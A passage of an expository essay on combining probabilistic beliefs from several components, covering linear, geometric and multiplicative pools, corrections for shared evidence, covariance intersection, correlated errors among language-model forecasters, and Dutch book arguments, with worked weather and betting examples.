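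The model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people said whether a light and a sound had the same cause. When they said no, they tended to place the sound too far from the light. An ideal observer makes the same error, because random noise in hearing sometimes makes a sound seem further from the light than it is, and separate causes seem more likely on those trials.

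*Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) similarly summarizes later behavioural research as showing that people gradually shift from combining a sight and a sound to treating them separately as the distance between them grows. A rule that always multiplies can't explain this shift.

### A layered rule

The same calculation gives a general rule for a reasoner that doesn't know whether its components are rivals or partial experts. Let H₁ to Hₘ be different accounts of how the components are related, exactly one of which is true, and let r stand for all their reports. The law of total probability gives

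P(x | r) = P(H₁ | r)P(x | r, H₁) + … + P(Hₘ | r)P(x | r, Hₘ)

Within each account, the reasoner multiplies the reports that are independent evidence under that account, correcting for the prior. It then averages across the accounts, weighting each in proportion to its prior probability times the probability of the reports under it. This is Bayesian model averaging if a different single component is right under each account, and the multiplicative pool if the only account is that all the components have independent evidence.

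Suppose two thermometers have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the temperature could be anywhere in a 40-degree range. There is a 90% chance that both work, a 5% chance that only the first does and a 5% chance that only the second does. A broken thermometer is equally likely to show any temperature in the range. If the readings differ by d degrees, Bayes' rule multiplies the initial 9-to-1 odds that both work by about 11.3 × e^(−d²/4).

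| Difference between readings | 1° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 6° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that both thermometers work | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

If the readings are 2 and 3 degrees, the reasoner's distribution has almost all its probability in one narrow peak at 2.5 degrees, as in a product. If they are 2 and 8 degrees, it has two peaks of nearly equal size, one at each reading, as in a mixture. If they are 2 and 6 degrees, it has about 65% of its probability around 4 degrees and the rest split between the two readings.

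The reports change the weights that the layered rule puts on the accounts, so the rule isn't a linear pool with fixed weights. To use it, the reasoner also has to list the accounts in advance and know how probable the reports would be under each, which is the usual difficulty for a supra-Bayesian.

Sometimes the reports don't help to choose between the two accounts. With a prior of one half, two reports of 0.7 for snow combine to 0.7 if the components are rivals and to 0.845 if they have independent evidence. If both accounts are equally probable and predicted these reports equally well, the layered rule gives 0.77. A record of past outcomes would help, because it should snow after about 70% of such pairs of reports if the components are rivals and about 84% if they have independent evidence. People also seem to learn about such relationships. *Repeated exposure to either consistently spatiotemporally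 congruent or consistently incongruent audiovisual stimuli* (2022) reports that repeatedly seeing and hearing matched or mismatched signals changes people's prior for a common cause.

### Pools from the cost of information

*Belief Aggregation Under Costly Information* (Mudekereza, 2026) also argues that the right rule depends on how the components formed their beliefs, but uses a different model. Each component starts with a reference belief p and can run experiments that might move it to another belief q. An experiment's cost is the average difficulty of the moves it might cause. The group keeps only the beliefs that every component could justify within its budget for experiments.

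A limit on average cost wouldn't rule anything out, because a component could reach any belief cheaply by running an expensive experiment only rarely. Mudekereza therefore divides the average cost by the probability of reaching the belief. The lowest possible cost per occurrence then equals a measure of distance between p and q called a *Bregman divergence*. The best-known example is relative entropy:

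D(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) × log[q(x) ÷ p(x)]

The order of p and q matters because D(q‖p) and D(p‖q) usually differ. Penalizing the move from p to q gives D(q‖p). Mudekereza also considers a version in which the penalty is the regret from forecasting with q when p is the benchmark. With log loss, this regret is D(p‖q), the extra loss that someone who believes p would expect from using q.

When exactly one belief fits every budget, that belief is a geometric pool if the budgets limit the cost of moving, and a linear pool if they limit the regret. In the weather example, with natural logarithms, only the geometric pool fits when A and B each have a budget of 0.407 for the cost of moving, and only the linear pool fits when each has a budget of 0.310 for the regret. The linear result also holds for many other Bregman divergences. If the divergence comes from a sum of separate terms for each outcome, limiting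 the cost of moving can also produce the power means that arise in some betting markets.

These results assume a finite list of outcomes, and that the reference beliefs and the surviving belief give every outcome a positive probability. In the regret version, the set of beliefs within each component's budget must also be convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The most restrictive assumption is that only one belief survives. With slightly smaller budgets, A and B would have no belief in common, and with slightly larger ones they would have many. Mudekereza shows that if the budgets are large enough, the shared set contains the linear, geometric, power and multiplicative pools. One suggested interpretation is that the single belief results from a discussion that ended in consensus.

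The multiplicative result is much weaker. Mudekereza proves only that there are reference beliefs, budgets and a divergence for which the product is the single survivor. The proof uses beliefs whose product equals a geometric pool of two of them, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The result doesn't show that components with private evidence should multiply their probabilities.

Dietrich and List denied that linear pooling has an epistemic justification, and Mudekereza offers one. But this justification assumes that a belief is acceptable to the group only if it falls within every component's budget. The weights come from the budgets and the reference beliefs, not from how likely each component is to be right. The model is therefore better suited to components that must agree on a belief than to rivals or partial experts.

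### Components that fit neither reading

Some parts of a reasoner don't produce probabilities to pool. In a mixture-of-experts language model, a router usually sends each piece of text to a few specialized sub-networks, and the model adds up their weighted outputs. Those outputs are usually lists of numbers that later layers process, not probabilities for the next word. The model calculates probabilities only at the end, so this sum is not a linear pool.

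A habit assigns probabilities to actions, not to states of the world. Taking an umbrella on nine mornings out of ten doesn't mean giving rain a probability of 0.9. Two habits can conflict without either being false. But a habit may still contain information, because past experience shaped it, and a reasoner can use that information like an instrument reading. If a person took an umbrella on 60 of 100 mornings before rain and on 20 of 100 mornings before dry weather, seeing that person take one should triple the reasoner's odds of rain.

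Personas are harder to classify because their role depends on the question. A language model might continue a story in the voice of an optimist or a pessimist. If the question is which words come next, the personas are rival hypotheses, since normally only one character speaks at a time. A mixture is then appropriate, with weights that change after each new sentence. If the question is whether it will snow tomorrow, neither persona is a hypothesis about the weather, and neither necessarily has evidence the other lacks. Averaging their forecasts would make the answer depend on how gloomy the pessimist is, and multiplying them would count the same network's knowledge twice. A reasoner could still use past forecasts to learn how much each persona exaggerates and correct for it.

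## What happens when components share evidence

Multiplying the components' probabilities is right if their evidence is independent, and geometric averaging suits components that have all seen the same evidence. In most minds, the components share only some of their evidence. Two forecasting modules might use the same satellite image while each also has its own instrument, and two language models might have learned from mostly the same web pages. Multiplying their probabilities counts the shared evidence twice, while averaging loses some of the evidence that only one component has.

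### One example under every rule

Suppose snow and dry weather are equally likely at first. Components A and B both see a satellite image that is four times as probable before snow as before dry weather. A also has a barometer reading with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of snow, and B has a humidity reading with a ratio of 3. All three pieces of evidence are independent given the weather. A's odds on snow are then 4 × 2 = 8, a probability of 0.889, and B's are 4 × 3 = 12, a probability of 0.923.

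A reasoner that had seen all the evidence would have odds of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, which none of the three pools gives.

| | Odds on snow | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 24 | 0.960 |
| Multiplicative pool | 96 | 0.990 |
| Geometric pool | 9.8 | 0.907 |
| Linear pool | 9.6 | 0.906 |

Multiplying 8 by 12 counts the image twice. The geometric pool takes the square root of 8 × 12, which equals 4 × √2 × √3, so it counts the image once but gives each private reading only half its weight. The linear pool gives almost the same probability. Both averages are below B's own 0.923, even though A's barometer is further evidence of snow. A betting market wouldn't fix this, because Kelly bettors with equal wealth would produce the linear pool's figure, and exponential bettors with equal risk tolerance would produce the geometric pool's.

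The errors grow with the number of components. If ten components all see the image and each has a private reading with a ratio of 2, the correct odds are 4 × 2¹⁰, or 4,096. Multiplying the components' odds gives more than a billion, and the geometric pool gives 8.

### Dividing out the shared evidence

The exact correction is to divide by the ratio that the reasoner has counted too often: 8 × 12 ÷ 4 = 24. For n components that share a prior and some evidence, the formula is

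odds = (odds₁ × … × oddsₙ) ÷ (prior odds × shared ratio)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the multiplicative pool with the shared evidence moved into the prior. After seeing the image, A and B both have odds of 4. A's barometer reading then doubles those odds, and B's humidity reading triples them.

Dietrich and List say that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling is right when a piece of evidence has reached some of the components but not all, and they refer to a more complicated, recursive rule for such cases. But if the reasoner knows which components saw which evidence, it can apply the same principle as before, dividing the product by each piece of evidence's ratio once for every component after the first that used it. If three of five components read the same bulletin, with a ratio of 4, the reasoner divides by 4², or 16.

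To apply the correction, the reasoner doesn't need the image itself. It needs the image's likelihood ratio, and it needs to know which components used the image and that their other evidence is independent given the weather. The reports alone don't supply any of this. Odds of 8 and 12 are compatible with very different answers, depending on the strength of what A and B share:

| Ratio of the shared evidence | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
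|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct odds | 96 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Correct probability | 0.990 | 0.960 | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.857 |

If the shared ratio is 8, A has no private evidence and the reasoner should adopt B's probability. If it is 16, both components have private evidence against snow, so the combined probability is lower than either component's. The two averages stay near 0.907 in every column.

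### Counting the prior twice

Multiplying components' odds can count a shared prior more than once too. Suppose two components start with a 0.1 probability of snow, and independent evidence raises each to 0.5. Multiplying their odds leaves the probability at 0.5. The correct calculation counts the prior once and gives odds of 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, a probability of 0.9.

The Bayesian committee machine, which Volker Tresp proposed in 2000, applies the multiplicative pool to large data sets. It splits the data among n modules, and each module updates the same prior on its own part. Multiplying the results counts the prior n times, so the machine divides by the prior n − 1 times to leave one copy. The answer is usually approximate, because two parts of the data can be related in ways that the predicted quantity doesn't account for.

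Leaving out the division can cause large errors. Suppose ten modules estimate a temperature. Their shared prior is a bell curve centred on 0 degrees with a variance of 16. Each module's data alone point to 8 degrees with the same variance, so each module's posterior is centred on 4 degrees with a variance of 8. Multiplying the ten posteriors gives a centre of 4 degrees and a variance of 0.8. Dividing out the nine extra copies of the prior moves the centre to 7.3 degrees and raises the variance to 1.5. The uncorrected estimate is more than three degrees too low, and its variance is too small.

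A designer can avoid the division by starting each of n components from the nth root of the prior. In the snow example, each of the two components would start at odds of 1/3 instead of 1/9 and reach 3 after its evidence, and 3 × 3 gives the correct odds of 9.

### When nobody knows the overlap

Engineers who combine estimates from several sensors often don't know what information those estimates share. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, describe a road network in which cars, pedestrians' devices and ground stations all exchange estimates of where everything is. Soon nobody can trace which sensor supplied which information, and a car may receive its own measurement back from another car as if it were new.

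Repeated multiplication is dangerous because it can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose A has odds of 2 on some claim, B has odds of 3 from independent evidence, and the prior is even. A sends its odds to B, which multiplies them by its own and correctly gets 6. B then sends 6 to A, which multiplies again and gets 12. One more message from A takes B to 72, a probability of 0.986, although no new evidence has entered the system since the first message.

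Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced *covariance intersection* in 1997 to prevent this. For two estimates of one number, x_A with variance V_A and x_B with variance V_B, it chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and sets

1 ÷ V = ω ÷ V_A + (1 − ω) ÷ V_B

x = V × [ω × x_A ÷ V_A + (1 − ω) × x_B ÷ V_B]

For bell curves, covariance intersection is exactly the geometric pool, because raising a bell curve to the power ω divides its variance by ω, and multiplying two bell curves adds the reciprocals of their variances. The usual formula for independent estimates is the same except that both weights are 1.

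Engineers call an estimate *conservative* if its stated variance is at least as large as its actual average squared error. Covariance intersection guarantees a conservative result for any correlation between the errors, as long as both inputs are conservative. In one dimension the proof is short. The error of the combined estimate is V times a weighted average of A's error divided by V_A and B's error divided by V_B. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. So the average squared error is at most

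V² × [ω ÷ V_A + (1 − ω) ÷ V_B] = V² ÷ V = V

The correlation never enters the argument.

The guarantee can make the combined variance larger than necessary. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they were independent, the combined variance would be 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. The paper calls such a gap "the price of not knowing the correlation". If the variances are 1 and 4, the best choice is ω = 1, which ignores the worse estimate completely. *State Estimation* (2026) criticizes the method as pessimistic because it cannot use whatever independent information the estimates contain.

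Components with different specialities lose less from sharing evidence. Suppose A locates a storm with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and B's variances are the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction, so the total falls from 10 to 3.6. If the estimates were independent, they could be combined to bring the total down to 1.8. Forsling and colleagues also say that covariance intersection helps most when each estimate is accurate where the other is poor, and hardly at all when the two are alike.

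Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest possible bound for combining two components' estimates when the correlation between them is completely unknown. With three or more components, a tighter bound may exist.

*Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) raises the opposite complaint, that geometric averaging is often not cautious enough. If even one input is overconfident, the result probably will be too, and the combined variance doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are. A geometric pool combines estimates of 0 and 10 degrees, each with a variance of 1, into an estimate of 5 degrees with a variance of 1. A linear pool also has a mean of 5, but its variance is 26 because the estimates disagree. This is a good reason to prefer the linear pool if a sensor may be broken.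 If the sensors are sound and only their overlap is in doubt, the geometric pool's narrower estimate is safe.

### How little a correlated opinion adds

A reasoner that can measure the correlation can do better than guard against the worst case. Winkler developed a model for this in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, which has fairly simple formulas if the errors are bell-shaped. Let s_A and s_B be the standard deviations of two components' errors, and ρ the correlation between them. With a flat prior, the best estimate gives A a weight of

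(s_B² − ρ × s_A × s_B) ÷ (s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ × s_A × s_B)

and B the remaining weight, so that the two sum to 1.

These weights can be negative. Suppose s_A is 1, s_B is 2 and ρ is 0.8. A's weight is then 4/3 and B's is −1/3, so if A reads 10 degrees and B reads 13, the best estimate is 9, which no average with positive weights could give. The estimate is below both readings because B tends to make the same errors as A, but larger, so a reading from B that is well above A's suggests that both are too high.

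If all n components are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, each error has a common part, which accounts for a share ρ of the variance, and a private part. Averaging makes the private parts cancel out but leaves the common part alone. The variance of the average is

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express this as an equivalent number of independent sources. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains the idea: find the number of independent experts who would leave the decision maker with the same variance. In this simple case it is

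n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 components are worth | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| 10 components are worth | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 1.26 |
| 100 components are worth | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.98 | 1.29 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.30 |

A hundred components with a correlation of 0.5 are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein's *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) likewise reports that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

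Knowing the correlation is still not as good as knowing the shared evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they have seen some of the same information. Suppose A and B each average ten equally good thermometer readings, five of which they share, and each average has a variance of 1. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best estimate from the two averages has a variance of 0.75, but someone with all fifteen readings could get 0.67. Together, the two averages count each shared reading twice, and the reasoner can't correct for this from the averages alone. If it also knew the average of the five shared readings, it could subtract the extra copy and reach 0.67.

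### Evidence, not components

Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for shared information and multiplicative pooling for private information. Their advice is sound in both cases, but they leave out the cases in between, where some information is shared and some is private. In the satellite image example, the two methods add similar amounts of log loss, an average of 0.030 bits per forecast for geometric pooling and 0.036 for multiplicative pooling.

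The advice works better when applied to pieces of evidence instead of to components. The reasoner can geometrically pool the odds that A and B would have given after seeing only the image, then multiply the result by the likelihood ratio from each component's private evidence. This also works if they read the image differently. Suppose A thinks the image favours snow by 4 to 1 and B thinks 6 to 1. Their private ratios are 2 and 3, so they report odds of 8 and 18. The geometric mean of 4 and 6 is 4.9, and multiplying it by 2 and 3 gives odds of 29, or a probability of 0.967.

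If the reasoner can't separate the evidence, it can use a rule between the two pools. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* calls it generalized multiplicative pooling:

P(x) = π(x)¹⁻ᵂ × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ ÷ Z

Here π is the shared prior and W is the sum of the weights, which no longer has to be 1. The rule is the geometric pool when W is 1 and the multiplicative pool when every weight is 1. The paper shows that this form of rule is exactly right for estimates of a single number with bell-shaped errors and known correlations. For n equally accurate components with the same correlation ρ between each pair, each weight is 1 ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ], so W is the equivalent number of independent components.

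In the example with the image, a weight of 0.70 for each component gives odds of 24.4, which is almost exactly right because two errors cancel out. The weights count the image 1.4 times and each private reading only 0.7 times. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* finds a similar trade-off for weighted sums of forecasts, where the best weights overcount the shared information in order to lose less of the private information. Fixed weights can be right on average but wrong on most days, because the cancellation depends on how strong the shared evidence is. If the image favoured neither answer, for example, A and B would report odds of 2 and 3, and weights of 0.70 would give combined odds of 3.5 instead of the correct 6.

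### Components that learned from the same data

If the components are copies of one network that have each read a different document, the designer can apply the exact correction. The shared part is the probability the network assigns without any document, which the designer can measure. This works only if the documents are independent of each other. Two news reports based on the same press release would need a further correction.

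Separately trained models have no common starting point to consult, though they may have learned from much the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how similar their errors are, using forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers might have been in the training data left 414, and the average on those was 0.78. The paper describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and says the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

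Under Clemen and Winkler's formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The formula assumes bell-shaped errors, so it is only a rough guide for yes/no questions. A high correlation doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. Forecasters who all made perfect use of every available fact would give identical forecasts, and so make identical errors whenever something unforeseeable happened.

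That explanation doesn't work for questions with known answers, where a model can be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so for models that are accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. Part of this may be due to the questions, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and more likely to mislead the better models. Even so, the link with accuracy gives little reason to expect newer and better models to be more independent.

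A mind built from such models should start near the geometric pool, then use a record of past questions to decide how far to move towards multiplication. For three models with an error correlation of 0.77, the formula suggests weights of 0.39 each, totalling 1.18. If all three give a claim a probability of 0.8 and the prior is even, the result is 0.84, compared with 0.80 from the geometric pool and 0.98 from multiplication.

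The record of past forecasts also helps when the shared evidence is wrong, a problem that removing duplicates doesn't fix. Suppose a false claim appears all over the web and every model has learned it. Geometric pooling counts the claim only once, but still gives it full weight. The reasoner can't detect the error from the models' agreement, only by checking past forecasts against what happened. It should then move the pooled probability back towards the prior on questions of that kind.

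A designer may gain more by changing the components than by adjusting the weights. Suppose one module has an error variance of 1. Adding an equally accurate module with a correlation of 0.77 lowers the variance to 0.89. Adding a module with twice the error variance but a correlation of only 0.2 lowers it to 0.79. The less accurate module is the better addition because more of its information is new.

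## When pooling exposes the whole to sure losses

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a reasoner accepts at its own prices and that together lose money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a passing remark by Frank Ramsey started a long debate about what such a loss proves. The argument assumes that a reasoner who gives a claim a probability of 0.3 is willing to buy or sell, for 0.30, a share that pays 1 if the claim is true. If the reasoner's prices form a probability distribution, each bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any set of them. A set that always lost money would have a negative expected profit, so no Dutch book is possible.

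Pooling can expose the reasoner to sure losses even if each subagent's own probabilities are coherent. The pooled betting prices may be inconsistent with each other at one moment, or today's prices may be inconsistent with the ones the reasoner will set tomorrow.

### Pooling one question at a time

Suppose the weather reasoner pools each yes/no question separately by taking the geometric mean of the components' odds. A's odds on rain are 4 and B's are 1/9. Their geometric mean is 2/3, which is a probability of 0.4. Snow also gets 0.4, and dry weather stays at 0.1 because both components give it 0.1.

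Each figure is a reasonable answer to its own question, but the three add up to only 0.9. A bettor can buy all three shares and make a sure profit of 0.10 on every set.

A linear pool with the same weights on every question avoids sure losses, because its prices add up to 1 if each component's probabilities do. That guarantee fails if the weights vary. Suppose A gets a weight of 0.6 on rain, B gets 0.6 on snow, and the other component gets 0.4 each time. Rain and snow both cost 0.52, and the three prices add up to 1.14. The bettor profits by selling the reasoner one share of each.

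Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, study local pooling rules, which settle each question using only the components' probabilities for that question. If the questions have enough logical connections, the only local rules that preserve certain kinds of unanimous agreement and always give coherent results are linear pools with the same weights for every question. If the questions are logically independent, such as whether there will be a blizzard and whether interest rates will rise, many other local rules are safe too. The reasoner could take geometric means of odds on those two questions without risking a Dutch book, because every pair of probabilities for them is coherent.

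Real markets also misprice connected questions. Polymarket lets people trade shares in the possible outcomes of future events. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million there from inconsistent prices, either within one market or across related ones.

### Pooling before and after the news

The second Dutch book works against a reasoner that uses a linear pool and keeps the weights equal after A and B update. In the weather example, its probability for snow given no rain is 0.818 today, but if it learns tomorrow morning that it won't rain, it will price snow at 0.694. A bettor who knows this rule can sell the reasoner a bet on snow at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one.

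The bettor first has to make sure that rain doesn't spoil the plan. It sells the reasoner three bets today, all at the reasoner's own prices:

- a share that pays 1 if it snows, for 0.450
- a bet that pays 0.818 if it rains, for 0.818 × 0.45 = 0.368
- a side bet that pays 0.124 if it doesn't rain, for 0.124 × 0.55 = 0.068

The first two together cost 0.818 and return 0.818 if it rains, so they work as a bet on snow that the bettor cancels and refunds in case of rain. The stake of the side bet is 0.818 − 0.694 = 0.124. If news of no rain comes in the morning, the bettor buys back the snow share for 0.694.

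| The reasoner's money | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the three bets | −0.886 | −0.886 |
| Receives from the bet on rain | 0.818 | 0 |
| Receives from the side bet | 0 | 0.124 |
| Receives for the snow share | 0 | 0.694 |
| Total | −0.068 | −0.068 |

Without the side bet, the reasoner would lose nothing if it rained and 0.124 if it didn't. The side bet spreads that loss over both cases. Nobody could guarantee a loss for A or B alone, because each updates by Bayes' rule.

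If the reasoner also updates its weights by Bayes' rule, a snow share costs 0.818 both before and after the news, so the bettor has no gap to exploit. Geometric pooling over rain, snow and dry weather gives a price of 0.739 both times. But the reasoner must always use that list of outcomes, because if it sometimes pools over "wet or dry" instead, it will buy a dry share at 0.150 and sell it back at 0.10.

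### Overruling a unanimous opinion

An example from Russell and colleagues shows that these two remedies work differently. A company's board has two equal blocs. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other gives the reverse. Both blocs think the two outcomes are independent.

A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs give this a probability of 5/9, which makes the bet worth about $20,600, so the board accepts. The anvil factory then fails. The broker now offers a second bet that costs $18,000 and returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The blocs' average probability for this is 1/2, so the bet seems worth $18,500 and the board accepts again. It has paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory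 had succeeded, the broker would have offered a similar bet on the balloon factory's success.

Geometric pooling gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4. The board then gives "exactly one succeeds" a probability of 1/2, values the first bet at $18,500 and refuses it. It avoids the sure loss by turning down a bet that every member favoured.

With reweighting, the board accepts the first bet and refuses the second. The bloc that was pessimistic about anvils thought their failure twice as likely as the other bloc did, so its weight rises to 2/3. That bloc is optimistic about balloons, so the probability that the balloon factory fails drops to 4/9, and the second bet is worth only about $16,400.

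Russell and colleagues prove that a rule for pooling two equally weighted components can't avoid this kind of overruling if it uses only their current probabilities. Such a rule can't both commute with updating and keep every probability on which the components agree. The result doesn't apply to the reweighted pool, because that pool also uses its stored weights.

Pettigrew's blog post *A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018) bases a separate betting argument on the overruling. If a pooled distribution is not a linear pool of the components, there is a set of bets that the whole considers fair but every component expects to lose money on. For example, a reasoner that uses the geometric pool will pay 0.150 for a dry share, although A and B both value it at 0.10. This isn't a Dutch book, because the share pays off on a dry day.

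The proof treats each distribution as a point in space. The linear pools of A and B form the line segment between their points. If the pooled distribution lies outside that segment, a flat boundary can separate it from the segment, and the direction at right angles to the boundary gives the stakes of the bets.

The guarantee for linear pools covers only choices between two options. Suppose rain gear is worth 1 on a rainy day, snow gear is worth 1 on a snowy day, and each is worth nothing otherwise, while a mixed kit is always worth 0.6. A would choose the rain gear and B the snow gear, but under the linear pool each has an expected value of only 0.45, so the reasoner would choose the mixed kit. This seems sensible, because the reasoner doesn't know which component to believe.

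Evidence that reaches only one component can also lead to a Dutch book. Suppose A alone will learn tomorrow whether it will rain. If A rules out rain, the equal-weight linear pool averages A's 0.5 for snow with B's unchanged 0.8 to get 0.65. The gap from 0.818 is now larger, and the same kind of book guarantees the bettor about 0.09. Dietrich (2016), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, points out that the bettor needs only the news about rain, so a member of the group could place the bets. Geometric pooling gives snow 0.739 whether A, B or both receive the news.

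Dietrich proves that under two mild conditions, only weighted geometric rules always handle such news correctly when it just rules out some of the listed outcomes. The conditions are that small changes in opinion never cause jumps in the result, and that if every component considers all outcomes equally likely, the whole does too. A reasoner with a linear pool can do equally well, but it must pass A's news to B and update the weights before it pools.

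### Repairing local answers

Inconsistent prices at one moment are easier to exploit than a bad updating rule, since a bettor only has to add them up and doesn't need to predict how the reasoner will change its mind. They are also harder to prevent. Reweighting requires the reasoner to store one extra number for each component, while pooling all its questions jointly requires a probability for every combination of answers. The number of combinations doubles with each logically independent yes/no question. Dietrich and List add that the number of distinct events grows even faster. Five such questions have 32 combinations but about 4.3 billion events.

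A reasoner with limited memory therefore has to pool many questions locally. A linear pool with constant weights is safe if every component answers every question coherently, but *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* notes that in practice even experts may be incoherent. Experts may also leave questions unanswered. Suppose B gives 0.8 for snow and 0.1 for dry weather but gives no probability for rain. Averaging the available answers gives 0.8 for rain, 0.45 for snow and 0.1 for dry weather, which add up to 1.35.

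One repair is to move the prices to the nearest coherent distribution. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared differences, the prices of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 each rise by a thirtieth, to 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133. This improves the Brier score by about 0.003 whether it rains, snows or stays dry. If the reasoner instead measures distance by a version of relative entropy, it rescales the prices to 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111.

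Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed a method that pools and repairs in one step. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, describes it as choosing the coherent distribution P that minimizes

Σᵢ Σₓ d(P(x), Pᵢ(x))

where d is a measure of distance, such as the squared difference, and the inner sum covers only the questions that component i answered. No component has to answer everything.

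Pettigrew objects that the result can depend on whether a component states something its other answers already imply. B's answers for snow and dry weather commit it to 0.1 for rain. The method with squared differences gives rain 0.45 if B states this, but 0.625 if B leaves it out, because A's is then the only opinion about rain. The reasoner could fill in such gaps first, but it would have to work out how the questions constrain one another, which is part of the work local pooling was meant to avoid. Finding the nearest coherent distribution has the same difficulty when many questions are connected. On Polymarket, the number of comparisons in a naive search for mispriced combinations grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

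If the components themselves are incoherent, the reasoner also has to decide whether to repair their probabilities before or after pooling. Suppose one component gives snow 0.6 and no snow 0.2, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the final probability of snow is:

| Pool and repair | Repair, then pool | Pool, then repair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, least squares | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Linear, rescaling | 0.50 | 0.45 |
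| Geometric, least squares | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Geometric, rescaling | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pettigrew's *Aggregating incoherent credences* (2017) reports that this pattern holds generally for a claim and its negation. If the reasoner combines linear pooling with least-squares repair, or geometric pooling with rescaling, it gets the same answer whether it pools first, repairs first, or does both in one step. The other two combinations sometimes give different answers.

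A reasoner can use this finding to choose a repair that suits its pool, but not to choose the pool. The finding also has exceptions when there are more questions. With three or more outcomes, a least-squares repair sometimes has to stop at zero to avoid a negative probability, and the order of pooling and repairing can then matter for linear pools. The geometric combination still works for any list of mutually exclusive outcomes. But if the reasoner adds "wet" as a fourth question to rain, snow and dry weather, pooling and repairing in one step gives dry weather a probability of 0.144 instead of 0.150.

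Another approach avoids incoherence from the start. In the second part of *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, Dietrich and List propose pooling probabilities only for a few basic questions, the *premises*, and deriving all other probabilities from those. For example, a reasoner might pool the probabilities of rain and of heat, then calculate the probability of both using an estimate of their correlation.

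The reasoner still has to obtain that estimate, which may itself require pooling. Dietrich and List also show that if the premises have certain logical connections, a reasoner that preserves unanimous opinions must again pool opinions on the premises linearly. They accept that this approach may override agreement on derived questions, and they think such agreement can be "spurious". For example, Laura and Ray both assign a probability of 0.09 to limited damage in both sectors, but for opposite reasons.

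The hardest part is choosing the premises, and there is no purely formal test for doing so. The weather reasoner could first pool the odds that tomorrow is wet, then the odds of snow if it is wet. Geometric means then give rain 0.45, snow 0.45 and dry weather 0.10. It could equally well first pool the odds of rain, then the odds of snow if it doesn't rain, which gives rain 0.40, snow 0.443 and dry weather 0.157. Both results are coherent, but the concert ticket is worth buying only under the second.

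### When nobody is betting

Critics have long objected that the possibility of a Dutch book proves little about rational belief. Christensen (1996) reports their complaint that no clever bookie both knows a person's degrees of belief and can force that person to bet. The parts of a mind are usually even harder for a bookie to observe. A reasoner that saw a Dutch book coming could also refuse the first bet, although it would then no longer be acting on its own prices.

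An earlier example of Christensen's, which Easwaran and Stern retell in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, challenges the argument about updating more directly. A husband gives rain a probability of 25% and his wife gives it 50%. A bookie bets with each of them at odds they consider fair, and the couple loses $1 in total whether or not it rains. Christensen concludes that since spouses needn't agree about rain, the same kind of loss can't show that one person's beliefs today and tomorrow must fit together.

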